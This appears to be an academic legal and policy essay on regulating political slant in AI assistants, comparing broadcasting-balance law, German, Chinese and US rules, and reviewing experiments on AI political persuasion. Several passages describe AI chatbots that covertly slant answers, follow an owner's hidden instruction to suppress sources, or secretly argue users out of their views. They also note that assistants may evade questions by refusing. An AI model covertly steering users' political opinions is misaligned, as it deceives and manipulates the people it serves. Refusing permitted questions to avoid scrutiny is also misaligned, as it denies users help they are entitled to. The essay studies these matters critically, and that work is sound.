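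American courts have been less receptive. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court refused to make newspapers print replies from politicians they had attacked, even though many cities had only one paper by then. The Texas law in *Moody* likewise covered only the biggest platforms. In 1997 the Court did let Congress require cable companies to carry local television stations, but a cable company physically controlled what reached a subscriber's home, and the rule did not depend on the stations' opinions. A ChatGPT user, by contrast, can open Claude or Gemini in another window. Scale may therefore support an American rule that keeps the market open to competitors, but not one that requires the largest assistant to be fair.

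A different kind of reply rests on freedom of thought, which Article 9 of the Convention and Article 10 of the Charter protect separately from freedom of expression. A state may restrict how people act on their beliefs, but no public interest can justify restricting the beliefs themselves. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, listed freedom from impermissible alteration of one's thoughts as an element of this right. If an assistant changed people's opinions by means they could not detect, their need for protection might be greater than the assistant's need for protection from the state.

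The word "impermissible" is hard to apply, because every good argument alters someone's thoughts and courts have said little about when persuasion becomes impermissible. The right to freedom of thought also primarily binds states, so a user could invoke it against a company only indirectly, by arguing that the state had failed to protect them. A more serious problem for supporters of regulation is that a government that adjusted assistants to give citizens healthier opinions would threaten freedom of thought more clearly than most companies do.

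The reply is strongest in case C, where an assistant secretly uses what it knows about a person to change their mind. A ban on such tailoring would restrict the method and leave the company free to argue for the same view openly. The reply is weak in case A, where the lean is unintended, reaches everyone, and isn't hidden. In case B, it supports telling users about the owner's instruction but not forbidding the view the owner prefers.

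Taken with the case law, these replies favour some rules much more than others. The table assumes a private company's assistant and lawful answers.

| Rule | European free-expression law | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Test for lean and keep records | Very likely valid | Probably valid, though courts have not settled how strictly to review it |
| Publish the system prompt | Very likely valid, with protection for trade secrets | Probably valid if the duty is factual and not too burdensome |
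| Publish a rating of the assistant's politics | Possible if the law defines the method | Doubtful |
| Let users switch off personalised political answers | Very likely valid | Probably valid |
| Ban concealed tailoring meant to change opinions | Valid if narrowly defined | Uncertain |
| Keep answers politically balanced | Possible only under a new and precise law | Almost certainly invalid |
| Favour or avoid a particular view | Almost certainly invalid | Almost certainly invalid |

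US and European law differ most over a duty of balance. In the United States, better drafting would not save a law imposing one, because the aim itself is the problem. In Europe, pluralism is a legitimate aim, and the main obstacles are defining the duty precisely and having the authority to impose it. The Commission cannot create a standard of balance by supervising compliance with Article 35. A legislature would have to define the standard openly, explain why disclosure is not enough, and defend the result in court.

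## The case for direct duties of impartiality or pluralism

Existing law mostly deals with slant indirectly, as a risk to elections, a false advertisement or a misuse of personal data. Supporters of direct duties think legislatures should openly write rules on slant itself. A parliament would vote on the statute, which would set out the standard and name the authority that applies it, and courts could review the result.

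Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, the media authority of Germany's most populous state, has made part of this case. Its *Medienintermediäre in die Verantwortung nehmen* (2025) warns that search engines and social networks may endanger diversity because they select and present so much of what people read. An assistant has more influence over what they read because it also writes the answer.

A duty of impartiality requires a single speaker to treat the sides of a controversy fairly, while a duty of pluralism concerns the range of views the public can find, within one service or across several. Broadcasting law has included both for decades.

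### Due impartiality on British television and radio

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Communications Act's duty of due impartiality through its Broadcasting Code. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme, so a broadcaster need not give every side equal time. On major controversies, the broadcaster must include a wide range of significant views and give each due weight, either in one programme or across a linked series.

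The Act also forbids a channel from broadcasting its own opinions on political controversies, although presenters and guests may give theirs if other views are also presented. A similar rule for assistants would apply directly to case B, where the owner orders the slant. An authority would have to show that the view came from the owner, but not how far the answers leaned overall.

In 2019 Ofcom fined RT, a channel funded by the Russian state, £200,000 over seven programmes, most of them about the Salisbury poisonings or the war in Syria. RT argued that Ofcom should have taken account of the opposing view that dominated the rest of the media. The High Court rejected RT's challenge, as did the Court of Appeal in 2021. On that reasoning, the provider of a slanted assistant could not defend itself by pointing out that users can read other opinions elsewhere.

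Ofcom's method is harder to transfer to AI assistants than its standard. Its staff can watch a recording of a programme that every viewer saw in the same form. Users of an assistant receive different answers, and someone may ask one question about rent control and never return to the subject. A regulator would have to judge balance "across a series" from a set of test answers that no user had read.

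### The fairness doctrine and the scarcity of frequencies

From 1949 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applied a looser rule, the fairness doctrine. Stations had to cover controversial issues of public importance and give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. Each station chose the issues, speakers and format, and the FCC intervened only if those choices were unreasonable.

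The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). A Pennsylvania station had broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused Cook free time to reply. The Court reasoned that because far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, the government had to license a few speakers and exclude the rest, and could require those it licensed to share their airtime. The Court put the rights of listeners before those of broadcasters.

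Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Court unanimously struck down Florida's right of reply for newspapers without mentioning *Red Lion*. The usual explanation for the difference is scarcity. Nobody needs a government licence to print a newspaper, and many papers' local monopolies came from economics, not from a physical limit that the state had to manage.

The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987 after concluding that stations were avoiding controversial subjects so they would not owe anyone airtime. News and talk programmes then spread quickly on AM radio, which fits that conclusion, although music's move to FM in the same years may also explain the growth. The doctrine required stations to cover controversial issues, which should have prevented such avoidance, but the FCC hardly ever enforced that requirement. A duty of balance for AI assistants would carry the same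 risk of avoidance, because refusing a question is the easiest way to avoid giving an unbalanced answer.

The scarcity argument applies poorly to AI assistants, which use no broadcast frequencies and which anyone in most democracies may launch without a licence. The closest equivalent to spectrum scarcity is the cost of training a leading model, which only a few companies can afford. But that is an economic barrier, like the one in *Tornillo*, and models that anyone can download and adapt lower it.

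Another justification for regulating broadcasters is pervasiveness: broadcasts reach people at home whether or not they have chosen a particular message. The Supreme Court relied on it in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), a case about indecent language on the radio. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it declined to extend either the scarcity or the pervasiveness argument to the internet, partly because people seldom come across online material by accident. Users of an assistant also choose to ask their questions, but someone who relies on it for homework, work and health advice may absorb a political slant they did not choose. This version of the argument is more persuasive than scarcity, though American courts have not adopted it.

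European judges have been more receptive. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights voted nine to eight to uphold a British ban on political advertising on television and radio, citing the immediate and powerful effect of broadcasting. The court saw no evidence at the time that the internet had taken over that influence. A legislature that wanted to regulate assistants on the same ground would need evidence that they now have comparable power.

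### *NIT v. Moldova*

The same court's leading decision on balance in broadcasting is *NIT S.R.L. v. Republic of Moldova* (2022). NIT was a private television channel with a national licence, and Moldovan law required its news to be balanced. The regulator found that NIT's bulletins favoured the opposition Communist Party and attacked the government without giving the other side a proper hearing. After several lighter penalties, the regulator revoked the licence in 2012. The Grand Chamber, which decides the court's most important cases, held by 14 votes to 3 that the revocation did not violate freedom of expression.

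The court distinguished internal pluralism, a range of views within one channel, from external pluralism, a range of channels with different views. It held that states may combine the two, and that one may make up for a lack of the other. Moldova had few national channels at the time, which strengthened the case for requiring balance within each. The court also gave weight to the fact that the penalties had increased gradually and that NIT could still publish online and apply for a new licence after a year.

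*NIT* is the best legal support for a European duty of balance on assistants, because the court accepted that a state may punish a private company for one-sided but lawful news. But the judgment does not oblige any state to adopt such a duty, and it concerned a licensed broadcaster's news bulletins, whereas an assistant answers questions on every subject. The court's reasoning also weakens the case for requiring each assistant to be balanced if rivals with different leanings are available.

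The facts also support the sceptics, because a state body took an opposition channel off the air over how it covered the government. Even if the regulator acted properly, any country that adopts such a duty has to trust its regulator to be as strict with the government's supporters as with its critics.

### The German State Media Treaty

Germany has its own balance rules for broadcasters, but for online services its State Media Treaty focuses on how people find journalism. The treaty covers media intermediaries, which are services that collect, select and present content to the public. According to Hartung's *Auch die KI hat ihre Grenzen*, the treaty's duties apply to intermediaries that average more than one million users a month.

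Section 93 requires an intermediary to publish the main criteria by which it selects and ranks content, and to explain in plain language how its algorithms work. Section 94 forbids intermediaries that have a particularly strong influence on the visibility of journalistic content to discriminate against it. An intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria without good reason, or if the criteria unfairly and systematically hinder journalistic content.

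On 14 July 2026, the commission that represents the country's 14 media authorities announced that German media law applied to Google's AI Overviews and to Perplexity, an AI search service (Reuters' *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media law*). The authorities treat such a service as a content provider when it writes an answer and as an intermediary when it chooses the links. Oster and Busch also apply sections 93 and 94 to the links, because they lead to other people's content.

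The commission found that Google's summaries push links to journalism down the page. It counted this as prohibited discrimination because it regards the summaries as Google's own content, according to The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*. It objected to Perplexity's missing transparency information and lack of a representative in Germany. Both companies had a month to appeal. The Decoder doubts that moving the links would achieve much, because studies show that users rarely click on sources once they have an answer. Google disputes those studies.

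Neither decision concerned an answer's political slant, and sections 93 and 94 contain no standard for judging it. The sections could still apply to slant in the choice of sources. For example, the February 2025 instruction that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation was a selection criterion. An intermediary that concealed such an instruction would probably breach section 93, and newspapers that lost visibility could complain under section 94.

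German authorities may also face a jurisdictional problem because Google's European base is in Ireland. In 2023, in a case that Google and others had brought in Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that a member state may not impose general duties on a whole category of online services based in other member states. Google could argue that sections 93 and 94 impose such duties.

The German states are rewriting the treaty. Their Broadcasting Commission adopted key points for a new Digital Media State Treaty on 22 October 2025 (Meese, 2025, *Broadcasting Commission publishes key points for new state digital media treaty*). For AI services, it listed options that included compulsory links to sources, responsibility for AI-generated content and a plausibility check of answers against reliable sources (Rundfunkkommission, 2025). In September, taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) confirmed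 that the states want to regulate AI information systems.

Oster and Busch propose a separate legal category for AI search engines. Providers would have to cite and link their sources, disclose how they select and rank them, make especially trustworthy outlets easy to find, and be open about targeting. Most of these duties don't restrict what an answer concludes. But someone would have to decide which outlets are trustworthy, or which sources are reliable enough for a plausibility check, and those decisions could tilt the answers.

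The states try to avoid that problem in a consultation draft for social media feeds. Menschen Machen Medien's *Neue Regeln für große Plattformen* reports that at least one recommendation in five would have to come from outlets with "public value" status, though the states have not settled the figure. The criteria include investment in news, documentaries, local information and editorial staff. Media lawyer Jan Christopher Kalbhenn explains that the criteria involve no political assessment, so a right-wing outlet could qualify. Users could switch the quota off.

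A version for assistants might require a share of cited sources to come from such outlets. This would help if an assistant drew only on one side's newspapers, but it would not correct a lean the model learned in training.

### China's rules on the views of AI

China directly regulates the views that AI services express. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold core socialist values and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

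A February 2024 technical standard, the basis for a 2025 national standard, turns these values into tests. It lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of core socialist values. Providers must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the assistant must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a random sample of 1,000. The assistant must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample from a separate bank of forbidden questions.

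The standard also bars an assistant from refusing more than 5 percent of a sample of permitted questions, which cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. A company therefore can't comply by having its assistant avoid politics altogether.

The Chinese system shows that a state can test assistants' political answers on a large scale and make market access depend on the results, but not that a democracy could do so fairly. Testing is straightforward in China because the state sets the baseline and does not need its opponents to accept it. An impartiality regulator might use similar question banks and pass marks for a very different purpose, but a later government could then change what counts as balanced by changing the questions, without asking parliament to change the law.

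### The American order on "woke AI"

The US executive order of July 2025 applies only to AI that federal agencies buy. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order's description of the government as "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". A government has more freedom to choose products for its own staff than to regulate what private companies tell the public.

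In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. Models must meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires them to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools, and their developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the answers unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

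The neutrality principle covers two of the three test cases. The owner's secret instruction in case B would breach it, though the same instruction might be acceptable if users could easily read it. The deliberate, concealed lean tailored to each user in case C would also breach it. Its ban on encoding judgments does not cover the accidental lean in case A, although the truth-seeking principle might if the lean produced factual errors.

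Every agency must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, documentation on the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. It may also request system prompts, details of content filters and the results of bias tests, such as those that put matching political questions to a model. Vought also lets agencies ask about changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. A company that adjusted its model to comply with the DSA might therefore have to explain the change to a US agency.

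If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can terminate the contract. The guidance sets no numerical limit on bias and no common test, so each agency judges compliance for itself. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The order is less neutral than its principles suggest. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology and gives no conservative example. Vought's version of the neutrality principle omits the reference to diversity, but agencies still know what prompted the rule. Brookings contrasts the order with Joe Biden's AI order, which stressed protection against unlawful discrimination. A developer that adjusted its model to reduce racial stereotypes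 could have presented the change as compliance with federal policy in 2024 but might have to defend it as nonpartisan in 2026.

By late 2026 the order's clearest effects were on contracts and paperwork. Agencies had until 11 March to change their purchasing policies, and in May the US Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on applying the principles to its purchases. The order may also affect the public, because a company that sells a model to the government has little reason to train a separate one for everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in autumn 2025, a few months after the order, though they also had commercial reasons to do so.

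### A state attorney general's letters

Some pressure in the United States has come from officials who had no specific rule on AI bias to enforce. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after several chatbots were asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism and some put Trump last. Bailey suggested that the companies might have deceived consumers, and he demanded internal records about how they shaped their chatbots' answers. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to give a ranking.

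Consumer law can deal with a company that falsely advertises neutrality, but a ranking of presidents is largely a matter of opinion. The companies had no published standard for working out what ranking, if any, would have satisfied Bailey. The letters therefore support one argument for direct duties, since a published rule with an independent regulator would restrain officials better than an open-ended threat. They also show why many people would not trust elected officials to enforce such a rule.

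### Who decides what counts as balance

The regimes differ as much in who applies the standard as in the standard itself.

| Regime | What counts as acceptable | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| British broadcasting | Significant views receive due weight, and the channel's owner expresses no view | Ofcom, with review by the courts |
| US fairness doctrine, until 1987 | Contrasting views on important issues have a reasonable opportunity | The station at first, then the FCC if the choice was unreasonable |
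| Moldovan broadcasting in *NIT* | News is balanced between political sides | The broadcasting regulator, with review by the courts |
| German State Media Treaty | The intermediary publishes its criteria and does not unfairly disadvantage journalism | State media authorities, with review by the courts |
| Chinese generative AI rules | Answers conform to core socialist values | The Cyberspace Administration and its local offices |
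| US federal procurement | Answers are truthful and contain no hidden, intentional partisan judgments | Each purchasing agency, under White House guidance |

The fairness doctrine is the most cautious model for a direct duty on assistants, because the company would choose how to achieve balance and the regulator would intervene only if that choice was unreasonable. The regulator would still need a baseline for deciding what was unreasonable.

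Germany's media authorities are independent of the government, which matters because ministers have an interest in what assistants tell voters. Their joint organisation, die medienanstalten (2026), objects to a federal bill that would give most supervision of the AI Act to the Bundesnetzagentur. It wants the states to be responsible for all media matters. The authorities have an interest in the outcome, but a body designed to be independent of government is a better choice for judging political balance than a general market regulator.

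### Rules that prescribe no view

Legislators could also regulate slant openly without requiring balance. For example, a law could require every large provider to publish a value specification, a document that explains how the company wants its assistant to handle contested questions, and to test whether the assistant follows it and report the results. A conservative or socialist assistant could comply as easily as a neutral one. OpenAI already publishes such a document, the Model Spec, which instructs its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own.

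This would help with case A because the tests might reveal a lean that nobody intended. But a vague specification, like a vague advertisement, gives outsiders little to check. The law would therefore have to list the questions a specification must answer, such as when the assistant gives its own opinion and how it decides that a question is contested.

A narrower duty would require companies to disclose instructed slant, meaning any instruction intended to make the assistant favour a party, a politician or a side in a political dispute. It should cover directions to raters and trainers as well as system prompts, since otherwise an owner could move the instruction from the prompt into training. This duty fits case B best. The company could keep the slant but would have to tell users about it, preferably in the conversation, because few people read published prompts. The American exception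 for judgments that users can readily see shows that even a government hostile to "woke" models can accept disclosure instead of neutrality.

An owner who gave the order orally might escape detection, so the duty would work best with record-keeping and protection for whistleblowers. The duty also would not help in case A, where no instruction exists.

interface's *Einfluss KI-basierter Suchzusammenfassungsfunktionen auf unser Informationsökosystem* (2026), a position from a European technology think tank, proposes a different kind of disclosure. Compulsory "nutrition labels" would tell users about the quality of an AI summary's sources and the origin of its data. Such a label could reveal that an answer about rent control relied entirely on landlords' groups. It would not reveal a lean in the wording, and a rating of source quality would raise the problem of who rates the sources.

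An assistant might give users more control over its answers by letting them ask for a conservative, liberal or socialist perspective, see the best opposing argument, or switch off personalisation for political subjects. Switching off personalisation is particularly useful in case C.

However, people rarely change settings. Google's Preferred Sources feature lets users choose outlets to see more often, but The Decoder calls it a fig leaf and expects few people to maintain a list. The provider would still have to set a default for users who don't choose a perspective. Some users would choose one that only confirmed what they already thought. That may be bad for public debate, but a slant that people knowingly choose is easier to defend than one they haven't noticed.

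Legislators could also support competing assistants, which would bring external pluralism to the market. In its proposals for AI search summaries, interface puts competition first. It proposes developing and applying existing competition and digital law, with more public funding for independent journalism in the longer term. A law might also let people take their saved conversations and preferences to a rival assistant, since long-time users may be reluctant to start again. Governments could also fund open models for universities, newspapers or civic groups to adapt.

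Competition avoids the need for an official definition of balance, and *NIT* supports it as a legitimate way to secure pluralism. But competing assistants may not offer different perspectives, since they may run on the same few models, and separately trained models may learn similar opinions from similar text. If every leading assistant accidentally leaned the same way on immigration, users could not find a different view by switching between them, and providers would have no instruction to disclose. This is the strongest case for a direct duty. Even so, before giving a regulator power over the answers, a legislature could require providers to test for the shared lean and publish the results, and it could fund alternatives.

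## Whether slanted assistants change opinions, and for how long

Any rule on slant, from a duty of balance to simple disclosure, is easier to defend if slanted answers change what people think. The AI Act's ban on manipulation depends on such an effect, and the DSA's demands on a company depend on how severe and probable it is. Researchers have repeatedly shown that an AI model can shift political opinions in a single conversation. Evidence about months of ordinary use is much scarcer, and an eight-week experiment published in November 2026 found a far smaller effect.

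### How many people ask assistants about politics

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults from late September 2026. Twenty-one percent had used or planned to use AI before the midterm elections to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10 percent to decide whom to vote for. In a May survey described in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), only 15 percent said they were likely to learn about candidates from a chatbot, compared with 68 percent for news articles and 53 percent for social media.

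Survey questions about elections probably miss much of the relevant use, since someone who asks a chatbot whether rent control works may not think of it as election research. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 American adults, 23 percent said they used chatbots to learn more about a current issue and 24 percent to check something they had seen or heard. But 56 percent said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. The audience is growing in the United States, where AP-NORC (2026) found that daily chatbot use rose from 6 percent of adults in 2024 to 11 percent in 2026.

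### Assistants told to persuade

Most experiments test a model instructed to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, discussed one of 707 issues with one of 19 AI models, and then rated the statements again. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Under average conditions, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group that had no such conversation. Among people who initially disagreed, the difference was 15.2 points.

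The models persuaded best when they supplied a lot of information. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. The more persuasive settings also tended to produce more false claims, but telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A slant consisting only of true statements could therefore still be effective.

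Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some models information about the user, including their initial opinion and, in some versions, their age, gender and party. This made the models only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and never more than 1 point. The result is mildly reassuring about case C, the concealed lean tailored to each user. However, an assistant could learn much more from a year of conversations than these models were given in a few survey answers.

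*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested models that argued for a leading candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,000 Americans took part, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. After about six minutes with a model that supported Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump model moved a little over 2 points towards him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. A shift of a few points seldom changes a vote, because most people start well to one side of the middle of the scale.

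*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments (N = 19,145) in which seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Across 18,978 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI models moved people's views about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes. The effects on behaviour matter because the AI Act's ban requires a decision, not just a change of opinion.

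Part of the effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42 percent of the shift GPT-4o had produced remained. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the remaining share at about a third for the election experiments.

These experiments show what a model can do when it tries to persuade an attentive person. Hackenburg's participants were paid to take part, and those in the election study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). When an assistant describes rent control a little unfavourably to someone checking a fact, the persuasion is much weaker.

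### Slant that people are not told about

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied something closer to ordinary use. They gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without mentioning that it might be biased. In one task, participants used it to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Most treated it like a search engine, and 81 percent began by asking what the topic was. In another task, they played a mayor dividing a budget and could revise their plan after discussing it with the model.

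Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model raised education's share by 5 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. On the obscure topics, the biased models changed opinions significantly in five of eight comparisons with the neutral model.

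The biased models differed from the neutral one in what they emphasised, such as security or fairness, but not detectably in their persuasion techniques. This supports the view that slant can influence people without any technique that the AI Act's ban would cover. The neutral model also moved supporters of both parties towards the liberal position on topics that liberals usually favour. This is the closest these experiments come to case A, the unintended lean from training, though balanced information about an unfamiliar topic could have had the same effect.

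The study has important limits. The model is now old, the sample was small, and Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only immediately afterwards. They also gave the biased models explicit instructions on particular topics, so the slant was probably stronger than in most commercial assistants. People with no firm opinion on covenant marriage may be easier to persuade than people who have argued about immigration for years.

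Other researchers have studied slant in writing tools, which suggest the next words as someone types. In a 2023 experiment led by Maurice Jakesch, biased suggestions changed what people wrote about social media and the opinions of it they later reported. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people, in which attitudes also moved towards the AI's position. Suggested text differs from an answer to a question because the user may adopt it as their own words. But people increasingly ask assistants to draft emails and essays, so a slant could reach them this way too.

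### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

Most participants in the writing experiments did not notice the bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 54 percent of those who used a biased model recognised the bias. Their opinions shifted about as much as those of participants who did not recognise it, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from noticing.

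Warnings have had mixed results. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling people about an AI writing tool's bias, before or after they used it, did not reduce its influence. In contrast, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a message about political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. In that experiment, 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation about an economic question. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief lesson about AI also gave some protection.

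The task may explain the difference. Someone who hears an argument can discount it because of its source, but someone who accepts a suggested phrase may come to see it as their own. An assistant's ordinary answers fall between the two, so it is hard to predict how well a label would work on them. A warning can also make people less receptive to accurate information. In the ChatGPT experiment, the model had instructions to argue truthfully for positions that most economists share, and the warning made people less likely to accept them. A law requiring assistants to disclose a lean would give users information they are entitled to, but it might not cancel the lean's effect.

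### From one conversation to eight weeks

Single-session experiments cannot show how much influence builds up. They could overstate it, because researchers choose the topic, hold the participant's attention and measure opinions before the effect can fade. They could also understate it, because an assistant that people use every day has many more chances to influence them and may gain their trust. Multiplying one session's effect by the number of conversations in a year would be wrong, because people's opinions don't keep shifting by 9 points every day.

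*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested repeated exposure directly, randomly dividing 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

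The secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument.

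This is the strongest evidence so far against large cumulative effects. The chatbot resembled case B, where the owner orders the lean. It argued for a position instead of only tilting its descriptions, so a milder slant would presumably have had less effect. But the estimate is uncertain. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations. The true effect could then be zero or more than three times the estimate, though adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow that range. Even the top of the range is about a third of the effect of one open conversation.

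The effect may have been small because the subject rarely came up, giving the chatbot few chances to argue, or because the subject came up often but the arguments had little effect. If the first explanation is right, people who discuss politics with an assistant every day could be affected much more than the average participant. The experiment also covered only one economic policy, while a real slant could affect opinions on many subjects at once.

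A change of one percentage point, though small for an individual, could matter for a country. If ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU responded like Kalla's participants, about 1.6 million would change their answer. This would matter more under the DSA, where the number of people affected by a risk is a factor, than under the AI Act's ban, where the test is the effect on the average person.

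### How small shifts could add up

In a simple model, a slanted assistant shifts a user's opinion by *b* points each week on a 100-point scale, and a share *r* of the existing shift remains the next week. The total shift is *b* after one week and *b* + *rb* after two, and it approaches *b*/(1 − *r*) in the long run.

With *b* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.9, the shift is 0.2 points after one week, 0.38 after two and about 1.1 after eight. It levels off at 2 points, where the tenth that fades each week equals the 0.2 points the assistant adds. If the user then stopped using the assistant, about a quarter of a point would remain 20 weeks later.

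The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions. All the figures below are hypothetical.

| Assumption | Weekly shift | Share that survives each week | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 points |
| Opinions return faster to where they were | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 point |
| The user gradually stops responding | 0.2 at first, then 10 percent less each week | 0.9 | Peaks at about 0.8 points around week 10, then fades to zero |
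| Opposing sources push back by 0.15 a week | 0.05 after the pushback | 0.9 | 0.5 points |
| Opposing sources make earlier shifts fade faster | 0.2 | 0.7 | About 0.7 points |

About 40 percent of the opinion shift that Hackenburg and colleagues measured was left after a month. If it faded by the same proportion each week, it shrank by roughly 20 percent a week. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue for conspiracy theories and found that later corrections could reverse the effect. Corrections work best against false claims, though, and a slanted answer may not contain any.

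If the chatbot's influence was constant from week to week, the same model can extend Kalla's result beyond eight weeks. With a survival rate of 0.8, the shift of 0.034 standard deviations was already close to its maximum of about 0.04. With a rate of 0.9, it would eventually reach about 0.06. If nothing faded, it would reach about 0.22 after a year. An eight-week total is not enough to tell these possibilities apart, because a weak influence that lasts and a stronger one that fades can produce the same total.

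The effect may not fade at a steady rate either. People might forget most of an argument within days but retain a small part permanently. If a tenth of each week's 0.2 points were permanent, that part alone would add about 1 point a year in the model, without leveling off. A single follow-up after a month cannot rule this out.

Opinions can also spread between people. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulated a social network in which a biased AI altered the messages of 60 percent of users. As users influenced each other, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the AI's one-off bias. The shift was larger when the simulated users were less stubborn. An experiment like Kalla's could therefore miss part of the effect, since it measures only the people who used the chatbot. Real networks may not amplify slant this much, because the result depends on how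 readily the simulated users copy each other.

### The sceptical case

Sceptics argue that it is much harder to get people's attention than to persuade them once they are paying attention (Simon, 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*). Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, similarly separate receiving a message from accepting it. Simon reports their estimate that, with the cost of reaching people included, chatbots would cost a campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Chatbots would therefore save campaigns money, but not enough to transform elections.

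The attention argument applies better to campaigns than to the owner of a popular assistant, who already has an audience and spends almost nothing extra to slant the answers. But the owner cannot choose what people ask about. Many users want a recipe or code, and if the assistant kept bringing up taxes, they would soon get annoyed or notice the slant.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, its effects should already be visible in real politics, and finds no evidence of them. This is a reasonable challenge to predictions of dramatic influence, but it is weaker against cumulative slant, which could move opinion by a point or two without anyone being able to separate its effect from that of inflation or a scandal.

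Research on older media also supports the sceptics. Political advertising had small effects across 59 randomised experiments, regardless of the message or audience. Partisan news can have larger effects. A study that Fisher and colleagues cite estimated that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3 to 8 percent of its viewers to vote Republican. But Fox offered hours of openly political programming, and most people's use of an assistant involves far less politics.

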